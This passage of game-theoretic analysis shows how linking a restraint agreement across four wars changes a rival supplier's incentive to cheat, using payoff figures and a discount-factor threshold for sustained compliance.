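B also has less reason to leave if the agreement covers other wars. In the simple contest, a supplier whose client has a 15% chance without aid gets 15 per period from mutual restraint and 25 from open competition, so no amount of patience would make it comply. Now suppose that A and B back opposite sides in three more wars, each evenly balanced, and that one breach ends restraint in all four. Restraint is worth 15 + 150 = 165 per period to B, and open competition is worth 100. If B cheats, it may as well cheat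 everywhere, for almost 400 per period until A responds. With δ and L as in the repeated contest, B complies if:

165 ≥ 400 − 300δᴸ

That gives δᴸ ≥ 0.78. When detection and response together take six months, B has to expect the four contests to continue for about 26 months on average. An agreement covering only this war would have failed by month 3, but one covering all four could survive. The danger of linking the wars is that if A carried out its threat after its discovery in month 9, the supply of compute to eight armies would restart.
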